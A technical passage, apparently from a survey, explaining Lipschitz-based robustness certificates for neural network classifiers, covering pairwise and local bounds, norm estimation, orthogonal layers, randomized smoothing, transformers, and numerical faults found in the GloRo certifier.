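In many classifiers the last step is a fully connected layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the network's internal features. Let $w_j$ be the row of weights for class $j$. The gap between classes $c$ and $j$ is then the weighted sum of the features with weights $w_c - w_j$, plus a constant that perturbations don't affect. If $L_{\text{sub}}$ is a Lipschitz constant for everything before the last layer, a valid pairwise constant is

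$$L_{cj} = L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_c - w_j\|_2.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues give this pairwise version alongside the global one and use it in their experiments. It requires little extra computation, since the program calculates the distances between rows once (45 pairs for ten classes) and reuses them for every input.

This certificate is never worse than the global one if the global constant is $L_{\text{sub}}$ times the largest singular value of the last weight matrix, which is the most that matrix can stretch a vector. The difference $w_c - w_j$ is the transposed matrix applied to a vector with one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so $\|w_c - w_j\|_2$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest singular value. If a sharper method gives a smaller global constant for the whole network, the global certificate may be better. Both are valid, so a tester can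 take the larger radius for each input.

### What separate intervals lose

Bounding each logit separately assumes that the top logit can fall by its maximum while another rises by its maximum, even if no single perturbation can cause both. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* uses this assumption in its main certificate.

An appendix to the 2021 paper calls the assumption conservative and replaces it with a pairwise constant, the margin Lipschitz constant. The networks in that paper can return a class or ⊥, which means "not certified". With the pairwise constant, any answer other than ⊥ is still the original network's prediction and is stable within the budget.

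A network with the logits and constants of the worked example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose all three logits depend on a single input number $h$, with weights 0.94, 0.14 and −0.31, and equal 3.1, 1.9 and 1.6 at $h = 0$. The $\ell_2$ norm of the weights is just under 1, so $L = 1$ is a valid Lipschitz constant, and the differences between the first weight and the other two give the pairwise constants 0.8 and 1.25. Lowering $h$ reduces the first logit's lead over both of the others.

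| Decrease in $h$ | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.10 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| 0.60 | 2.54 | 1.82 | 1.79 |
| 0.85 | 2.30 | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| 1.20 | 1.97 | 1.73 | 1.97 |
| 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.07 |

The decision changes when $h$ has fallen by more than 1.2, which is exactly the radius that the pairwise constants certify. As $h$ falls, the second class's score also falls, but more slowly than the winner's, whereas its interval allows it to rise.

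The intervals above used $L = 1$ for every logit, and they are considerably tighter with each logit's own constant. With these constants, the gap to the second class can shrink by at most $0.94 + 0.14 = 1.08$ per unit, which gives a distance of 1.11. For the third class the sum is $0.94 + 0.31 = 1.25$, the same as the pairwise constant, because the first and third logits move in opposite directions. The resulting radius of 1.11 is larger than the 0.85 from the global constant, so the ranking in the worked example holds only when every interval uses the same $L$. But the global constant gives a larger radius for two logits that copy two different inputs. Each logit has a constant of 1, so the intervals allow the gap to shrink by 2 per unit, while the global constant of 1 limits this to 1.414.

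With the $\ell_\infty$ norm on the output, the global constant has no advantage over intervals that use the same $L$. A bound in that norm limits only the largest change in any logit, so it allows all of them to move by $L\varepsilon$ at once, and both certificates require a margin above $2L\varepsilon$.

Intervals remain useful because they need no Lipschitz constant. A program can push a range of input values through the network layer by layer and obtain a range for each logit. If the winner's lower end is $l_c$ and the rival's upper end is $u_j$, then $l_c > u_j$ proves the decision against class $j$, since

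$$F_c(x+\delta) \ge l_c > u_j \ge F_j(x+\delta).$$

A computer can check this kind of argument formally. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for doing so in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The framework propagates intervals through a network and checks certificates from outside programs against a formal definition of that network. The paper tests it on robustness problems, among others.

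### One score and a threshold

Many two-class systems compute a single score $F(x)$ and compare it with a threshold $t$. A spam filter, for example, may block a message if its score exceeds 0.5. The decision changes only if the score crosses the threshold, so it is certified when

$$|F(x) - t| > L\varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the score. The certified radius is $|F(x) - t|/L$. With a score of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and $L = 2$, it is 0.2. There is no factor of $\sqrt{2}$, because only one number moves. The drone controller's limit of 0.187 is a threshold of this kind.

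A classifier with two logits has the same form if the score is their difference and the threshold is 0. The pairwise constant is then the Lipschitz constant of the score. Brau and colleagues note that if such a score $F$ is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_2$ norm, $|F(x)|$ is at most the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. The two are equal if $F$ is the signed distance to the boundary, and the certified radius is then as large as possible.

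If the filter blocks a message only when $F(x) > t$, an allowed message whose score rises to exactly $t$ is still allowed, so equality in the margin condition is harmless. A blocked message whose score falls to exactly $t$ becomes allowed, which changes the decision. The strict inequality covers both cases.

The certified radius also depends on whether the score is a logit or a probability. Suppose a filter's logit has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the filter blocks messages with logits above 0. A message with a logit of 2 then has a certified radius of 2. The sigmoid converts this logit to a probability of 0.881 and the threshold to 0.5. The sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, so the probability does too, and the radius falls to $0.381/0.25 = 1.52$. No probability is more than 0.5 from the threshold, so this calculation can never certify a radius above 2, however large the logit. The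 radius is smaller because the sigmoid is flatter away from the threshold. Both scores give the same decision, so it is better to certify the logit.

### No larger radius from $L$ alone

Zhang and colleagues prove that the formula $m(x)/(2^{1/q}L)$ is tight if we know only that the network is $L$-Lipschitz. For any logits at $x$ and any $L$, there is a function with those logits and that Lipschitz constant whose top two logits become equal exactly at the certified radius.

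A classifier that takes a single number $t$ as input can have logits $3.1 - t/\sqrt{2}$, $1.9 + t/\sqrt{2}$ and 1.6. At $t = 0$ the logits are 3.1, 1.9 and 1.6. Changing $t$ moves the logit vector by the same distance in the $\ell_2$ norm, so $L = 1$. At $t \approx 0.85$ the first two logits are both 2.5, and beyond that the second class wins.

The network with weights 0.94, 0.14 and −0.31 also has these logits and satisfies $L = 1$, but its decision stays the same out to a radius of 1.2. A method that uses only the logits and $L$ must give both networks the same radius, and any radius above 0.85 would be false for one of them. Pairwise constants can certify 1.2 for this network because they differ between the two. The constant for the first two classes is 0.8 in this network and 1.414 in the other.

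The same holds for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where Zhang and colleagues also give an example with a natural classifier. Its inputs are lists of zeros and ones, so any two different inputs are $\ell_\infty$ distance 1 apart. The logit of each class is minus the distance to the nearest training example of that class. On a training example, the correct class has a logit of 0 and the other class has a logit of −1, so the margin is 1. Each logit has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified radius is $1/2$. No classifier can have a larger certified radius at both of two such examples from different classes, because the point halfway between them is at a distance of $1/2$ from each and can have only one label.

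The radius formula cannot be improved for a given $L$, but $L$ itself may be far larger than the network's smallest valid constant. Halving $L$ doubles every certified radius, so a better method of calculating $L$ can help. A tester can also use information that a global constant leaves out, such as the slope of the network near the input.

### Using the slope near the input

In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived a certificate from the gradient of each gap in a ball around the input. Tsuzuku and colleagues published the global version a year later. The gradient consists of the gap's slopes with respect to each input number. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the gap changes by the accumulated slope, which is at most the steepest slope on the way times the length of $\delta$. The steepest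 slope within a distance $R$ of $x$ therefore acts as a pairwise constant valid only inside that ball.

Write $S_j(R)$ for the largest size of the gradient of $g_j$ within distance $R$. The size is in the norm conjugate to the input norm, which is $\ell_2$ for an $\ell_2$ budget and $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The certified radius is

$$\max_{R > 0}\ \min\left\{\ \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x)}{S_j(R)},\ R\ \right\}.$$

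The cap at $R$ is necessary because the slopes outside the ball are unknown. Widening the ball raises the cap but may include steeper slopes, which would lower the ratio, so the best $R$ balances the cap against the ratio.

For example, let the gap to the only rival be 1.5, and let the steepest slope within distance $R$ be $0.5 + R$. With $R = 0.5$, the ratio of gap to slope is 1.5, but the cap limits the radius to 0.5. With $R = 2$, the ratio falls to 0.6. The certified radius is largest at $R = 1$, where the ratio and the cap are both 1. If the slope reaches 5 somewhere far from this input, a global constant for the gap must be at least 5 and certifies a radius of at most 0.3.

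Hein and Andriushchenko argue that this difference matters most for an ideal robust classifier, whose scores are nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them. The sharp transitions determine the global constant, which then applies even to inputs deep inside a flat region. In experiments with kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than those they obtained by bounding each logit globally. Part of the reduction comes from bounding the gap between logits directly, since the gradient norm of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two gradient norms.

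For a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere, so no cap applies and the certificate is exact. The certified radius is the distance to the decision boundary, which is the smallest value of $(w_c - w_j) \cdot x$ divided by the conjugate norm of $w_c - w_j$ over the other classes $j$. In the earlier example with 784 weights of ±0.05, a gap of 1.5 gives an $\ell_2$ radius of $1.5/1.4 = 1.07$ and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $1.5/39.2 = 0.038$. Moving every input by 0.038 in the direction that reduces the gap brings it to zero.

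Hein and Andriushchenko state their theorem for perturbations up to and including the radius, but they count a tie as a successful attack. A linear classifier reaches a tie exactly at the radius, so the perturbation must be strictly smaller than it here too.

Their certificate also adapts to limits on the input. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the search for the steepest slope can ignore points outside that range, which may give a larger radius. However, this approach takes more computation, because the steepest slope has to be bounded again around each input, while a global constant is calculated only once for the whole network. Hein and Andriushchenko warn that the work grows rapidly with the number of layers, because their method has to follow almost every path through the network separately.

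## Finding a valid bound on how far the scores can move

The margin condition requires a valid Lipschitz constant $L$, preferably close to the smallest valid one. For an existing network, a tester can compute an upper bound on the smallest constant from the weights. A developer training a new network can build it so that $L$ is at most 1. Averaging an existing network's predictions over random noise also produces a new classifier with a known constant.

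### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simplest upper bound is the one that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet, which multiplies the most that each layer can amplify a change. For layers $f_1, \dots, f_K$, with $\text{Lip}(f)$ for the smallest valid constant of $f$,

$$\text{Lip}(f_K \circ \cdots \circ f_1) \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} \text{Lip}(f_k).$$

In the $\ell_2$ norm, the Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ is the *spectral norm* $\|W\|_2$, the largest singular value of $W$. A convolution, which slides a small grid of weights called a kernel over an image, is also a linear map. Its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the large matrix that acts on the whole image, not of the kernel.

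Activation functions also contribute factors to the product. Luo and colleagues give Lipschitz constants of 1 for ReLU and tanh but about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. A network with ten GELU layers therefore needs an additional factor of $1.13^{10} \approx 3.4$, and the certificates would be invalid without it.

Many networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block computes $x + \phi(x)$, its Lipschitz constant is at most $1 + \text{Lip}(\phi)$, so ten blocks with $\text{Lip}(\phi) = 0.5$ give a bound of $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. Luo and colleagues extend this to any network without loops by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding up the products. Multiplying block by block gives the same total as summing over all the paths at once if each block's bound is its own sum over paths, although they describe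 it as much tighter. For example, two residual blocks whose $\phi$ have constants $a$ and $b$ give $(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab$.

The product takes little work to compute and is computed only once, after which each certificate needs one forward pass. But the product is usually far above the smallest valid constant, because the layers rarely reach their worst cases together.

### Approaching a norm from below or from above

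Computing singular values exactly takes time that grows with the cube of the matrix size. This is practical to do once for most fully connected layers, but not at every training step. The usual shortcut is *power iteration*, which starts with a random vector $v$ of length 1, multiplies it by $W$ and then by the transpose $W^\top$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round turns $v$ further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and $\|Wv\|_2$ is the estimate of the largest singular value.

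The spectral norm is the largest value of $\|Wv\|_2$ over all vectors of length 1, so no single $v$ of length 1 can give a larger value. Power iteration therefore approaches the norm from below, and stopping early gives an underestimate. Luo and colleagues at one point mistakenly call the result an upper-bound estimate. Brau and colleagues warn that an underestimate of $L$ inflates every certified radius.

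*Gram iteration* works on the matrix instead of on a vector. It sets $G_0 = W$ and repeatedly computes $G_{k+1} = G_k^\top G_k$, which squares all the singular values each time. The Frobenius norm $\|G_k\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. Undoing the $k$ squarings gives an upper bound:

$$\|W\|_2 \le \|G_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

As the squaring widens the gap between the largest singular value and the others, the bound falls towards the true norm. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1.9, and a starting vector with equal parts in both directions, the two methods give:

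| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.951 | 2.759 |
| 1 | 1.956 | 2.321 |
| 3 | 1.965 | 2.046 |
| 5 | 1.974 | 2.001 |

An error of 1.3% per layer compounds across layers. In a network with 20 such layers, five rounds of power iteration would make the product of the layer norms 23% too small and the certified radii 30% too large. Five rounds of Gram iteration would make the radii about 1% smaller than the exact norms allow, but still valid. The example is hard for power iteration because its speed depends on the ratio of the two singular values, which are close.

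Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, so each round takes more computation than a round of power iteration. Power iteration therefore makes sense during training, where a rough value is enough, and an upper bound makes sense for the final certificate. Rounding errors can still make either value wrong.

### Tighter bounds for a trained network

Finding the smallest valid constant is NP-hard in general, so practical methods look for a valid constant between it and the layer product. For example, consider a network with one input $x$ and two ReLU units whose output is $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $|x|$. The smallest valid constant is 1. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the layer product is 2, and a better method could at most halve the bound.

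Semidefinite programming does better here by using the fact that the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by $u$ and its output by $a$, then $a$ has the same sign as $u$ and is no larger, so $a(u - a) \ge 0$. Suppose $x$ changes by $\Delta$. The inputs of the two units change by $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, and their outputs by some $a$ and $b$. The squared change in the network's output is then

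$$(a+b)^2 \le (a+b)^2 + 2a(\Delta - a) + 2b(-\Delta - b) = \Delta^2 - (\Delta - a + b)^2 \le \Delta^2.$$

The first step adds two nonnegative terms, and the rest is algebra. The output therefore changes by at most $|\Delta|$, which proves that 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant.

For larger networks the method, called LipSDP, does the same with one inequality per unit. A solver chooses a non-negative weight for each inequality to find the smallest $t$ for which the weighted sum implies that the squared output change is at most $t$ times the squared input change. The Lipschitz constant is then at most $\sqrt{t}$. The proof works when a matrix built from the layers' weights and the solver's choices has no positive eigenvalues, which makes the problem a semidefinite program. This matrix has a row for every unit, so Luo and colleagues rate the approach as needing much more computation than the layer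 product. However, a tester solves the program only once, and each certificate still takes a single forward pass.

Another method, SeqLip, tightens the product by measuring how closely each layer's most-stretched output direction aligns with the input direction that the next layer stretches most. If these directions were independent and random, each pair of neighbouring layers in a wide network would reduce the bound by a factor of about $\pi$, for a total factor of about 3,000 across eight layers. Luo and colleagues point out that in real networks the directions are not independent. Dividing the product by this factor would therefore give only an estimate, which cannot certify a decision.

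### Bounds near one input

The local certificate of Hein and Andriushchenko needs the steepest slope in a ball around the input. In a ReLU network, the slope depends on which units are on. Propagating intervals through the network sorts the units into those that are on everywhere in the ball, those that are off everywhere, and those that may be either.

Luo and colleagues describe Fast-Lip, a method that uses knowledge of which units are always on or always off to bound how fast an output can change with each input number. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, and its five units would contribute 2, −1.5, 3, 0.4 and −0.1 to the slope for one input number when on. If the program proves that the units contributing 2 and −1.5 are always on and the one contributing 3 is always off, the slope is 0.5 plus whatever the last two add, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.9. Without this information, the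 slope could be as high as 5.4, because the three positive units might be on while the other two are off. Combining the largest slopes for all the input numbers gives a bound on the gradient.

For ReLU networks, LipMIP uses integer programming to find the exact local constant in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, but this takes longer. CLEVER is much faster. It measures the gradient at random points in the ball and estimates the maximum using extreme value theory. Its result is not a proven bound, because the steepest point may lie somewhere it did not sample.

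### Keeping weights orthogonal with a penalty

If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the whole network does too, so there is no need to estimate $L$ after training.

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so the result has a spectral norm of 1. However, the layer can still shrink changes in most directions. For example, a matrix with singular values 2 and 0.2 becomes one with singular values 1 and 0.1, so any change along the second direction shrinks tenfold. An *orthogonal* matrix, one with $W^\top W = I$, preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the composition rule gives an exact bound for a product of these matrices.

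Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, encourage orthogonality by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2.$$

Brau and colleagues show that when training follows the gradient of this penalty alone, with the step size and $\beta$ both set to 1/2, each step replaces $W$ with $W\left(I + \tfrac12(I - W^\top W)\right)$. This is also a step of a classical algorithm for finding a nearby orthogonal matrix. It changes a singular value $s$ to $s(3 - s^2)/2$, so a singular value of 0.5 converges quickly to 1, reaching 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in the first four steps.

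Training on the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and running the orthogonalization algorithm to convergence after every update would take too long, so the weights end up only nearly orthogonal. If each of 32 layers has a spectral norm of 1.01, the product of the norms is 1.37 rather than 1. The developer therefore still has to bound the norms after training and include them in the certificate.

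### Building orthogonality into the layer

*Parameterization* removes this problem. The optimizer adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and the layer computes its weights from $\theta$ with a formula that always returns an admissible matrix. One such formula is

$$W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top), \qquad \exp(A) = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{A^3}{6} + \cdots$$

The matrix $A = \theta - \theta^\top$ is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that $A^\top = -A$. Transposing the series for $W = \exp(A)$ term by term gives $W^\top = \exp(-A)$, which is the inverse of $W$, so $W^\top W = I$ for every $\theta$.

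For a 2-by-2 matrix with off-diagonal entries 0.9 and 0.4, the difference is 0.5, so

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \exp(A) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.878 & 0.479 \\ -0.479 & 0.878 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a rotation by 0.5 radians, which changes no lengths. A program has to truncate the infinite series, and stopping after $A^2/2$ gives a matrix with a spectral norm of 1.0078. Together, 32 such layers could stretch lengths by a factor of 1.28.

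The Cayley transform, $W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$, also gives an exactly orthogonal matrix for every skew-symmetric $A$. It doesn't need a truncated series, but it does require a matrix inverse. For a fully connected layer, computing and storing $W$ after training lets the network run as fast as any other.

Convolutions are harder to make 1-Lipschitz. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits a convolution into many small matrices, one per spatial frequency. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. A developer can apply the Cayley transform to each matrix, but the layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse on every input, even after training. Skew orthogonal convolutions instead use the exponential and approximate its series for every input, so they are also slower than ordinary convolutions at test time.

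Other layers have a 1-Lipschitz formula that includes the activation. The convex potential layer computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^\top \text{ReLU}(\theta x + b).$$

With a single input and $\theta = 1$, the layer's slope is 1 where the unit is off and $1 - 2 = -1$ where it is on. This gives a skip connection without the $1 + \text{Lip}(\phi)$ penalty. The formula depends on $\|\theta\|_2$, so underestimating that norm breaks the guarantee here as well.

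Several layers can also be constrained together, using the same condition as the semidefinite program. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) does this for residual blocks with any number of inner layers. It factors the matrix from the semidefinite condition into a triangular matrix, a block-diagonal matrix and the transpose of the triangular one. The condition holds when every diagonal block is positive definite, so the construction chooses weights that keep the blocks positive definite. The individual layers don't have to be 1-Lipschitz. The paper reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL, an earlier 1-Lipschitz residual layer, on 121 tabular datasets. The comparison gives little evidence about large image networks.

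### Training on the manifold of orthogonal matrices

Instead of computing orthogonal weights from free ones, the optimizer can move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. These matrices form a *manifold*, a smooth curved surface within the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it. The remedy is to keep only the part of the step that rotates the weights. If $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ and $\alpha$ is the step size, the update is

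$$S = \tfrac12\left(W^\top \nabla\ell - \nabla\ell^\top W\right), \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W \exp(-\alpha S).$$

Since $S$ is skew-symmetric, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with $W$.

Computing the exponential at every step used to be too slow for large networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, observe that large models train with small steps, typically around 0.001, so the exponent is small and a few terms of the series suffice. When the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, they approximate the exponential by the sum of $I$, the exponent and half its square. This stretches vectors by at most two parts in ten million per update. To stop such errors from accumulating, they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. The method adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update, and they used it to train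 networks with one and two billion parameters.

It applies only to square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues avoid kernels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels by one pixel, with learned orthogonal matrices before and after the shift.

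An earlier network that relied on power iteration occasionally overflowed in the 16-bit arithmetic that speeds up training. Another, based on Fourier transforms, required complex numbers, which hardware for 16-bit training handles poorly. A later network trains stably in 16 bits, but Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

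### Activations that preserve length

Orthogonal weights help less if the activations shrink the signal. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it sets negative values to zero and so discards any change in them. In the earlier network for $|x|$, both weight matrices had a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$. Scaling both norms down to 1 changes the output to $|x|/2$. The network is then 1-Lipschitz, but its slope is only half the permitted value, so any margin built from this output is half as large as it could be.

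The MaxMin activation, a special case of GroupSort, avoids the loss by sorting numbers in pairs, with the larger one first. This only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the norm of the vector. A network with MaxMin can also represent $|x|$ at full slope. The weights $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ turn $x$ into the pair $(x/\sqrt{2}, -x/\sqrt{2})$. Sorting gives $(|x|/\sqrt{2}, -|x|/\sqrt{2})$, and applying the same weights again gives $|x|$. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1.

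The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it preserves length too. Hu and colleagues apply it to a fixed share of the channels and leave the others unchanged. They prove that applying it to half the channels is equivalent to MaxMin, up to an orthogonal matrix before and after, because the larger of $a$ and $b$ is $(a + b + |a - b|)/2$ and the smaller is $(a + b - |a - b|)/2$.

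Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, even with ReLU, 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set. The known results of this kind cover only networks with a single output, and it is an open question whether they extend to networks that output a vector of logits.

### Averaging over random noise

*Randomized smoothing* works with any existing classifier, called the *base classifier*. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input number and records the base classifier's answer, does this many times, and returns the most common class. Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier returns class $i$ on the noisy input. These probabilities change smoothly with $x$ even if the base classifier's answers change abruptly.

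Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse, the *probit* function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. The smoothed score of class $i$ is $G_i(x) = \Phi^{-1}(p_i(x))$. Each $G_i$ is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz in the $\ell_2$ norm for any base classifier, by a lemma from 2019.

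Suppose the base classifier has a flat boundary and $x$ lies at a distance $d$ inside the region of class A. The noise leaves $x$ in that region with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, so the score is $d/\sigma$. It falls by exactly $1/\sigma$ for each unit that $x$ moves towards the boundary. This rate is the constant in the lemma, so no other base classifier can make the score fall faster.

The radius now follows from the margin rule. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Their scores can each move by $1/\sigma$ per unit, so the gap has a pairwise constant of $2/\sigma$, and the certified radius is

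$$r(x) = \frac{G_A(x) - G_B(x)}{2/\sigma} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The factor is 2 rather than $\sqrt{2}$ because the lemma limits each score separately, not the whole vector of scores. For the flat boundary with two classes, the formula returns exactly $d$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.08$, the radius is 0.67. The probabilities themselves have a Lipschitz constant of $0.399/\sigma \approx 0.8$, where 0.399 is the steepest slope of $\Phi$, so a certificate based on them would give a radius of only $0.82/1.6 = 0.51$.

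The formula is exact, but for a real network a program has to estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. An unlucky sample could make $p_A$ look larger than it is, so the program uses a lower confidence limit for $p_A$ and one minus that limit for $p_B$. The certificate is valid unless the true $p_A$ is below the limit, which happens with at most a chosen probability, often 0.1%.

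Using more noisy copies raises the lower limit on $p_A$. Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$, the permitted failure probability is 0.1% and every copy receives the same label. With 1,000 copies, the lower limit is $0.001^{1/1000} \approx 0.993$ and the radius is 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 1.91. No finite number of copies can show that $p_A$ is 1, so the radius always has a maximum that depends on the number of copies.

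Hu and colleagues consider any chance of a false certificate unacceptable in security-critical uses, and object that reducing it takes many more copies. But in the example, lowering the failure probability from 0.1% to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies reduces the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. Their objection to the amount of computation is stronger, because smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, which has confined most evaluations to 1,000 test images or fewer.

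The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so a system that certifies with noise and then deploys the base classifier without noise has no guarantee.

### Why attention has no global constant

None of the global bounds above works for an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its central operation, dot-product attention, replaces each *token* (a vector representing one piece of the input) with a weighted average over all the tokens. It computes the weights by applying a softmax to products between tokens.

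Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. For example, let the input be two tokens, 0 and 10, each a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. The first token's products with the two tokens are both 0, so the weights are equal and its output is 5. If the first token changes to 0.1, the products become 0.01 and 1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the output rises to 7.3. If the second token is 100, the same change moves the output from 50 to almost 100. When the first token is 0 and the second is $x$, the slope of the first token's output with respect to the first token is $x^2/4 + 1/2$, which grows without limit as $x$ increases.

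Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs stay within a bounded region. Luo and colleagues list several bounds for this case, including one that grows with $n(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and with the square of the input's size. A later bound grows only with about $\sqrt{n}$ for a fixed region. Long texts therefore lead to large constants, and the layer product multiplies them across the depth of the network. Layer normalization, another standard part of a transformer, is also difficult to bound because it amplifies changes without limit as the entries of a token's vector become nearly equal.

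Researchers have tried replacing the components that prevent a useful bound. One early proposal scores two tokens by the negative of their squared distance instead of their product. In the example, the token at 10 would then have almost no influence on the one at 0. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound still worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer (2023) changes every component. It uses a scaled cosine similarity for the scores, subtracts the mean instead of applying layer normalization, and puts weights on the skip connections.

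As of 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stabilizing training than for certification. LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformer design but does not use attention. Randomized smoothing can certify an ordinary transformer whose input is continuous, such as an image, because its lemma holds for any base classifier.

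### Guarantees and costs side by side

| Route | Guarantee | Cost at test time | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Certain, if every norm is an upper bound | One forward pass | Not required, but radii are usually tiny without it |
| Semidefinite program | Certain, with a smaller constant | One forward pass, after one expensive optimization | Not required, but radii may stay small without it |
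| Local bound | Certain, within a ball around one input | A new calculation for every input | Not required |
| 1-Lipschitz network | Certain, if the layers meet the constraint exactly | One forward pass, slower with Fourier-based or series-based convolutions | Required |
| Randomized smoothing | Valid with a chosen probability, for the smoothed classifier | Thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes | Optional |

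## Checking that the bound holds in running code

The margin condition is a theorem about real numbers, but computers run the classifier and the certifier in floating point, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. The usual format for networks, float32, keeps about seven decimal digits. Because of rounding or a mistake in the code, a certifier that follows a correct proof can still certify an input whose prediction changes within the budget. A faulty certifier usually returns plausible radii, so a tester has to look for specific symptoms.

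| Fault | Effect on the certificate | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Layer norm estimated from below | Radius too large | The constant rises when the estimate runs for more rounds |
| Small safety term swamps a layer's true size | Radius too large, and worse as the weights shrink | Halving a ReLU layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights changes the constant, though the network computes the same function |
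| Code skips tied classes | No limit on the radius | An input with two equal top logits gets a certificate |
| Numbers too small to store become 0 | No limit on the radius | The constant is exactly 0 for a network whose output varies |
| Rounding in the classifier | Certificate can fail near its edge | The same input gets different gaps in float32 and in a more precise format |
| Input measured in the wrong units | Radius wrong by a fixed factor | Folding the input scaling into the first layer's weights changes the radius |
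| Probabilities used in place of logits | Radius too small or too large | Dividing all the logits and their constant by the same number changes the radius |

### Three faults in one certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three of these faults in GloRo, the code released with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. One was in its power iteration. When the code rescaled the vector after each round, it added $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless unless the length is tiny.

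Their small example has a single weight of $10^{-5}$ in the first layer, followed by weights of 1 and −1, so the logits are $10^{-5}x$ and $-10^{-5}x$. One round of power iteration multiplies a vector of length 1 by the square of the weight, giving a length of $10^{-10}$. Dividing by $10^{-10} + 10^{-9}$ then gives 0.09 instead of 1, and each later round shrinks the vector about tenfold again. GloRo estimated the layer's constant as $9.43 \times 10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-5}$, which makes every certified radius 6% too large. Stopping early did not cause this error, since correct power iteration is exact for a single weight from the start.

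The error can be far larger than 6%. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This left the network's function and its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. If a layer starts with a spectral norm of 1, the square of its norm falls below $10^{-9}$ after about 15 halvings, and the added term then dominates. GloRo then counted 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and certified at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.58, but a search within that budget found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could publish such a network and claim it is robust, and GloRo would appear to confirm the claim.

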